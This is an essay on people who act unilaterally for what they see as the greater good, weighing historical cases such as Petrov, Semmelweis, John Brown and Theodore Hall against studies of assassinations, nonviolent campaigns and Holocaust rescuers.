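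Morel's admirers seldom mention the campaign he began in 1920, after France stationed African soldiers in the occupied Rhineland. He accused them of mass rape in openly racist articles and a widely read pamphlet. The American commander in the Rhineland reported that the stories of wholesale atrocities were false. Morel had the same energy and talent for publicity as before and, as far as anyone can tell, was just as sincere. His earlier success gave readers a reason to believe him, and may also have given him a reason to trust his own judgment.

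### Stanislav Petrov

Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. He thought a real American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and he didn't yet trust the system. Ground radar showed nothing. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he later said he had been far from certain. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm.

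*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists Petrov among people who did good by acting unilaterally, but he is an odd choice. The Soviet military had assigned him to judge whether warnings were genuine, and he always said that he had only been doing his job. He showed independence and courage by trusting his own reasoning over the computer, but he didn't take over anyone else's task.

Petrov put others at risk. If the missiles had been real, his report of a false alarm would have used up most of the few minutes Soviet leaders had to respond. But the people at risk had, through their government, made that decision somebody's job. It is also uncertain how much depended on him. He had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted a warning of five missiles, as he did.

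### Ignaz Semmelweis

Semmelweis was an assistant physician in one of the two free maternity clinics at the Vienna General Hospital. Between 1841 and 1846 about 10% of the mothers in his clinic died, mostly of childbed fever, compared with about 4% in the other. The hospital admitted women to the two clinics on alternate days, so the patients should have been similar. The main difference between the clinics was that his trained medical students and the other trained midwives.

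In 1847 a colleague of Ignaz Semmelweis died of an illness very similar to childbed fever after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy. The medical students went straight from dissecting corpses to examining women in labour, but the midwives didn't. Semmelweis inferred that the students were carrying something deadly on their hands, and in May he made them wash in a chlorine solution. The death rate in his clinic fell from 18% in April to about 2% in June. In 1848 it was about 1.3%, the same as in the midwives' clinic.

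Up to this point Semmelweis was doing his job. He supervised the students, and the solution harmed only their skin. He became self-appointed when he set out to change how doctors everywhere delivered babies, which he had no power to impose. He argued badly. He mostly left it to friends to announce his results, published his own full account only in 1861, and then wrote open letters calling his opponents murderers. In 1865 his family and colleagues had him committed to an asylum, where he died two weeks later of an infected wound.

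Semmelweis's critics had some reason to doubt him. He blamed nearly every case of childbed fever on decaying organic matter and couldn't explain how it caused the disease. Doctors were slow to accept antiseptic methods until Louis Pasteur and Joseph Lister gave them a better theory. But most of the critics didn't try handwashing, though they could have done so without accepting his explanation.

If Semmelweis had been able to overrule his colleagues in every hospital in Europe, he would have saved a great many women. But the same power would have let Walter Freeman, who was just as sure of himself and as contemptuous of critics, perform even more lobotomies. Doctors at the time could have told the two men apart by their evidence, since Semmelweis had a comparison between similar groups of patients and Freeman had only his own opinion of how his patients were doing.

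### John Brown

On the night of 16 October 1859 John Brown, a white abolitionist, led 21 men into Harpers Ferry, Virginia, and seized the federal armoury. He hoped to arm enslaved people and start a revolt that would spread through the South, but very few joined him. The first person his men killed was Heyward Shepherd, a free black railway worker. US marines ended the raid after about 36 hours. By then the raiders had killed five people, and ten raiders were dead or dying, including two of Brown's sons. Virginia hanged Brown on 2 December.

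Brown's defenders point out that the United States held almost four million people in slavery. Enslaved people couldn't vote, and in 1857 the Supreme Court had ruled that black Americans could not be citizens. Hardly anyone now denies that a person may use force to escape slavery, and it is hard to see why others should not be allowed to help. Estlund's objection to vigilantes has little force here, because the courts were enforcing slavery. Brown also sought some kind of mandate. In 1858 he held a convention in Chatham, Canada, where mostly black delegates approved a constitution for the territory he meant to liberate. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and become the leading black abolitionist, said in 1881 that Brown had begun the war that ended slavery.

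Yet Douglass had refused to join the raid. When Brown told him the plan a few weeks beforehand, Douglass warned that Harpers Ferry was a trap and that Brown would never get out. Douglass shared Brown's aim and understood the South much better than he did. Brown was gambling with the lives of enslaved people as well as his own, since slaveholders were likely to take revenge on anyone they suspected of helping him. In Kansas in 1856, he and his followers had also dragged five pro-slavery settlers from their cabins at night and hacked them to death. Abraham Lincoln, who hated slavery, compared him in 1860 to an assassin who broods over a people's oppression until he "fancies himself commissioned by Heaven to liberate them".

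The raid is harder to defend than Brown's right to fight. He had almost no chance of succeeding, and a competent ally had told him so. Admirers often credit him instead with the Civil War, though the raid had a different aim and failed. It did frighten white Southerners and help the politicians who wanted to secede, but the country was already splitting, and nobody knows whether the war would otherwise have come much later. The war freed four million people and killed perhaps 700,000 soldiers.

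### Theodore Hall

Hall was a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where the United States built the atomic bomb. In October 1944, around his nineteenth birthday, he went to New York on leave and offered what he knew to Soviet intelligence. He later passed on details of how the plutonium bomb worked. Nobody had recruited him, and he acted from conviction. He said he had feared what the United States might do if it alone had the bomb, especially if another depression brought fascists to power. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but the government never charged him, probably because a trial would have revealed that it had broken Soviet codes. In 1997, aged 71, he wrote that his younger self "had the right end of the stick".

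The best argument for Hall is that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the Soviet Union acquired one, possibly because each side feared the other. Worrying about an American monopoly was not absurd either. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to tell the Soviet government about the bomb before they used it, because he feared an arms race. They refused, and Churchill wanted him watched. Since Bohr failed to persuade them, a junior physicist like Hall had little hope of doing so.

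But Bohr wanted governments to negotiate about the bomb, while Hall gave its design to Joseph Stalin, who had already killed millions of his own people. Nobody could take the information back, and because Hall kept his part secret for half a century, nobody could judge or correct what he had done. Some historians think the Soviet bomb made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, which began a war that killed more than two million people. Luck may also explain much of the long peace between the nuclear powers, since two nuclear arsenals create the risk that a false alarm will start a war, for example when a satellite mistakes sunlight for an attack.

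Most of this overstates what Hall changed. Klaus Fuchs, another physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets the same design in more detail, and neither man knew about the other. Soviet scientists would eventually have built a bomb without either spy, and historians often estimate that spying saved them a year or two. If so, Hall deserves credit or blame only for his share of what happened because the bomb came early, not for decades of peace or the whole arms race.

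Hall's case also fits the unilateralist's curse. Thousands of people worked at Los Alamos, many had doubts about the bomb, and nearly all of them kept the secret, but a handful were enough to give it away. Hall would have needed a strong reason to think that he, at 19, had seen something the others had missed. He was much less entitled to go ahead than Brown, who was at least trying to free people from an undoubted wrong.

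### What a list of cases leaves out

Anyone can extend such a list in either direction from memory, and both sides of the debate have done so. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that history might not favour their principle of conformity, and their critics responded by naming successful mavericks. But one commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* wrote that the only old technology he could think of that gave one person massive influence was weapons for killing important people, and that he regretted every such assassination that came to mind.

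People remember successes more readily than ordinary failures. Suppose 1,000 people appoint themselves to some great task and 50 succeed. If historians record half the successes but only 1% of the failures, their books will describe 25 successes and about ten failures. A reader would think roughly seven in ten such people succeed, when the true figure is one in 20. Semmelweis is famous partly because he turned out to be right. Other doctors in 1840s Vienna must have been just as certain about other causes of childbed fever, and hardly anyone has heard of them.

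The record can be biased against lone actors too. Disasters are memorable, which is why writers still discuss Thomas Austin, while some successes go unnoticed. The public didn't learn of Petrov's decision until the 1990s, and an accountant whose question prevents a fraud may never know that it did. So a list of cases probably includes too many triumphs and catastrophes, and too few people who made no difference.

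It is also hard to know what would have happened otherwise. Another commenter on the essay pointed out that if its inventor hadn't come up with the machine gun, someone else would have slightly later. The same may be true of handwashing. Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in Boston in 1843 that doctors were carrying childbed fever from patient to patient, and Lister's methods would probably have reached the maternity wards even if Semmelweis had never lived. Semmelweis certainly saved women in his own clinic, but his effect on medicine may have been small.

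A fair test would select people when they decided to act, before anyone knew the result, and compare their cases with similar ones where nobody acted. No study has done that for self-appointed actors. The nearest substitutes are large studies of assassins, mass campaigns and people who hid Jews from the Nazis. Unlike lists of heroes, these studies include failures or people who did nothing.

### Assassination attempts

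Georg Elser, a German carpenter acting alone, spent more than 30 nights in 1939 hiding in a Munich beer hall to build a bomb into a pillar behind the speaker's platform. It exploded on 8 November and killed eight people. Hitler had left 13 minutes earlier to catch a train, because bad weather had stopped him from flying to Berlin.

*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2007; final journal version 2009) used luck of this kind to measure the effects of assassinations. It compared successful attempts on leaders with failed ones. If chance decides whether the bullet hits, the two groups of countries should otherwise be alike, and they were similar in how democratic they were, whether they were at war, and how old their leaders were. Comparing countries where someone killed the leader with countries where nobody tried would be misleading, because assassins tend to strike in troubled times. Attempts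 were more than twice as common during wars, for example.

A search of newspaper archives found 298 attempts on the lives of national leaders between 1875 and 2004. In 251 of these the assassin fired the gun, set off the bomb or otherwise used the weapon, and 59 leaders died. Guns killed the leader about 30% of the time and bombs 7%. Bombs also killed about six times as many bystanders per attack as guns did.

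When an assassin killed an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to have become a democracy a year later than when the autocrat survived the attempt. The difference was still visible after 10 years but had mostly faded after 20. Later leaders were also more likely to take office lawfully. Killing a democratic leader did not change a country's institutions. The results for war were less clear. Successful assassinations seemed to intensify small conflicts and perhaps to shorten large ones, with little sign that they started new wars.

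About three-quarters of assassination attempts fail, so for a self-appointed assassin who hopes to bring democracy to his country, the effects of failure matter as well as those of success. Jones and Olken therefore estimated the two separately, comparing each with similar years in which nobody made an attempt. The table gives their results for autocracies in percentage points, along with the average effect of an attempt that has a 25% chance of killing the leader.

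| Outcome | If the autocrat dies | If he survives | Average per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of becoming a democracy within a year | +13 | −1 | +2.5 |
| Share of later changes of leader that are lawful | +16 to +21 | −6 to −7 | About 0 |

An autocrat who survives may tighten his grip, and since most do survive, this cancels much or all of the benefit. The figures in the last column suggest that someone who makes an attempt would probably get people killed for little or no expected gain in democracy. The separate estimates for success and failure are less reliable than the comparison of hits with misses, because assassins don't choose their moments at random. Several of the effects of failure were also too small to distinguish from zero.

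The researchers also found that attempts are more common in larger countries. Each doubling of the population added 0.35 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attempt, which averaged 2.4%. They suggest this is because a bigger country has more potential assassins but still only one leader. Bostrom and colleagues' model predicts this pattern.

The study provides little evidence about self-appointed actors in general. About 59% of the attackers acted alone, but the data don't show how many wanted democracy or revenge, or were following orders or delusions. The researchers left out coups, as well as plots that the police uncovered before the attack, so the true failure rate for people who set out to kill a leader must be higher than three-quarters. An average over 59 deaths also can't rule out a rare catastrophe. The killing of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, which helped to start the First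 World War, isn't in the data because he was the heir to the throne and not yet the ruler.

### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the American political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. Each campaign had at least 1,000 participants. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%.

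Chenoweth and Stephan attribute most of the difference to the number of participants. Almost anyone can join a strike or a boycott, including the old, the cautious and people with children, but few can or will join a guerrilla army. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 members and the average violent one about 50,000. Large crowds also include friends and relatives of soldiers and officials, which makes those soldiers and officials less willing to follow orders. Chenoweth later pointed out that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at its peak. This is a pattern in past cases, though activists have treated it as a law, and Chenoweth has since acknowledged exceptions, including the uprising that Bahrain's rulers crushed in 2011.

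More recent campaigns have done worse. In Chenoweth's data, extended to 2019, fewer than 34% of the nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, and only about 8% of the violent ones. Over the whole period, nonviolent campaigns still succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. Chenoweth suggested that governments had learned how to divide and outlast protesters, and that newer movements were smaller at their peak and relied too much on street demonstrations, which are easy to organise online but put less pressure on a government than strikes do.

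Other researchers dispute the comparison. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley showed in 2018 that protesters had thrown stones, rioted or burned buildings in many of the uprisings that the data classed as nonviolent, and that such unarmed violence often accompanied moves towards democracy. In 2020 Alexei Anisin added campaigns that he thought the original data had missed and put those with unarmed violence in a separate category. He concluded that strictly peaceful campaigns had no clear advantage over campaigns with unarmed violence. These criticisms weaken the idea that perfect nonviolent discipline makes a movement win much more than they weaken the finding that armed rebellion usually fails.

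People may also choose peaceful methods more often where the government is already weak or reluctant to shoot. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to allow for this, but they couldn't rule it out because revolutions can't be assigned at random. The data also leave out many early failures, such as protests that police break up before they reach 1,000 people, so anyone starting a movement can expect much worse odds than 53%.

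All this research is about campaigns with thousands of members, which excludes cases like John Brown and his 21 men, so it can't show how often people who act alone succeed. It does provide some evidence about how self-appointed organisers succeed. Nobody elects the person who calls the first strike, but she gets nowhere unless a great many others freely choose to join. A bad cause can attract a crowd too, but someone who needs 200,000 volunteers has to convince far more people than someone who needs only a bomb. The biologist with her mosquitoes doesn't have to convince anyone, so the success of mass movements is no evidence that she should go ahead.

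### People who rescued Jews

Oskar Schindler looked for chances to save people, but he may not have been typical. For *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), the American researchers Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed 406 people who had rescued Jews in Nazi-occupied Europe, 126 who had not, and 150 survivors. According to *The Psychology of Altruism*, a review of the book in First Things, only a third of the rescuers had started the relationship with the people they helped. The other 67% began to help because someone asked them to or because they met a particular person in need.

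A farmer who hides a family that knocks on his door isn't fully self-appointed, because the people he is trying to help asked him. The 67% figure also includes people who came across someone in need and offered help unasked, so the share who were asked may be lower.

Rescuers imposed risks on others without asking. First Things describes how they had to decide what danger was acceptable for husbands, wives and children who had no say and often didn't know about it. In occupied Poland the Germans could shoot a whole family for hiding one person. Few people would condemn the rescuers for taking these risks, since turning someone away usually meant his death.

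The Oliners thought character mattered more than circumstances. Facing History and Ourselves' *Understanding Rescue* quotes their view that rescuers "actively created, sought or recognized" opportunities that other people missed. They found that rescuers' parents had emphasized obedience less than other parents did, and that 87% of rescuers said they acted out of concern for fairness or for people in need. Survivors described their rescuers' motives similarly. Non-rescuers had known roughly as much as rescuers about what the Nazis were doing, and helping would have been no riskier for them.

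Federico Varese and Meir Yaish, two sociologists then at Oxford, reanalysed the Oliners' data in *The importance of being asked* (2000). They found that a direct request greatly increased the chance that someone would help, and that few people who were asked refused. In *Altruism*, an earlier version of the study, they suggested why a request mattered so much. People willing to help might not know how to begin, and might worry that a stranger asking for shelter was an informer. A request from a friend, or from someone a friend had sent, solved both problems. They concluded that more people would have helped if more had been asked.

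That is plausible, but a wrong choice could kill people in hiding, so they asked those they knew or had reason to trust. If one neighbour in ten had been willing to help and Jews could always tell which one, everyone they asked would have agreed, but asking the other nine would have achieved nothing. *The importance of being asked* accepts that some selection of this kind took place and suggests that rescuers had signalled their willingness beforehand. Requests surely brought in people who would otherwise have done nothing, but the data can't show how many.

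The Oliners' sample is another reason for caution. About 95% of the rescuers in it had been officially honoured by Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial. *Research*, a LessWrong post whose writer warns that he is not an expert, points out that only Jews could nominate a rescuer, so when the Nazis found and killed the people in hiding, there was often nobody left to make the nomination. The honours list therefore consists mainly of rescuers who succeeded. The Oliners also relied on memories more than 40 years old, and rescuers may have remembered their parents as kinder than they were. The study did at least include a comparison group of people who hadn't helped. Midlarsky (2005) complained that most research on rescuers was impressionistic, and that the few statistical studies tended to have small samples and no comparison group.

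These findings suggest that asking for help is better than waiting for a self-appointed hero to turn up. Asking one particular person also leaves that person no reason to wait for somebody else to act, as many bystanders did in the experiments.

People who were first asked to help could later appoint themselves. Yad Vashem's *the rescuer self* describes a gradual change from bystander to rescuer. Most people began by answering a request from a friend, an acquaintance or a friend of a friend, and then became more committed. *Research* retells an extreme example from the historian Mordecai Paldiel. A carpenter called Jonas meant to save one Jewish child but eventually saved twelve people. As more people came to him, he dug hiding places around his house at night, and when he had room for a few more, he stood at crossroads to stop Jews who were running away. In July 1944 he took in Miriam Krakinowsky,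 who had escaped from a column of forced labourers and at first didn't want to go with him.
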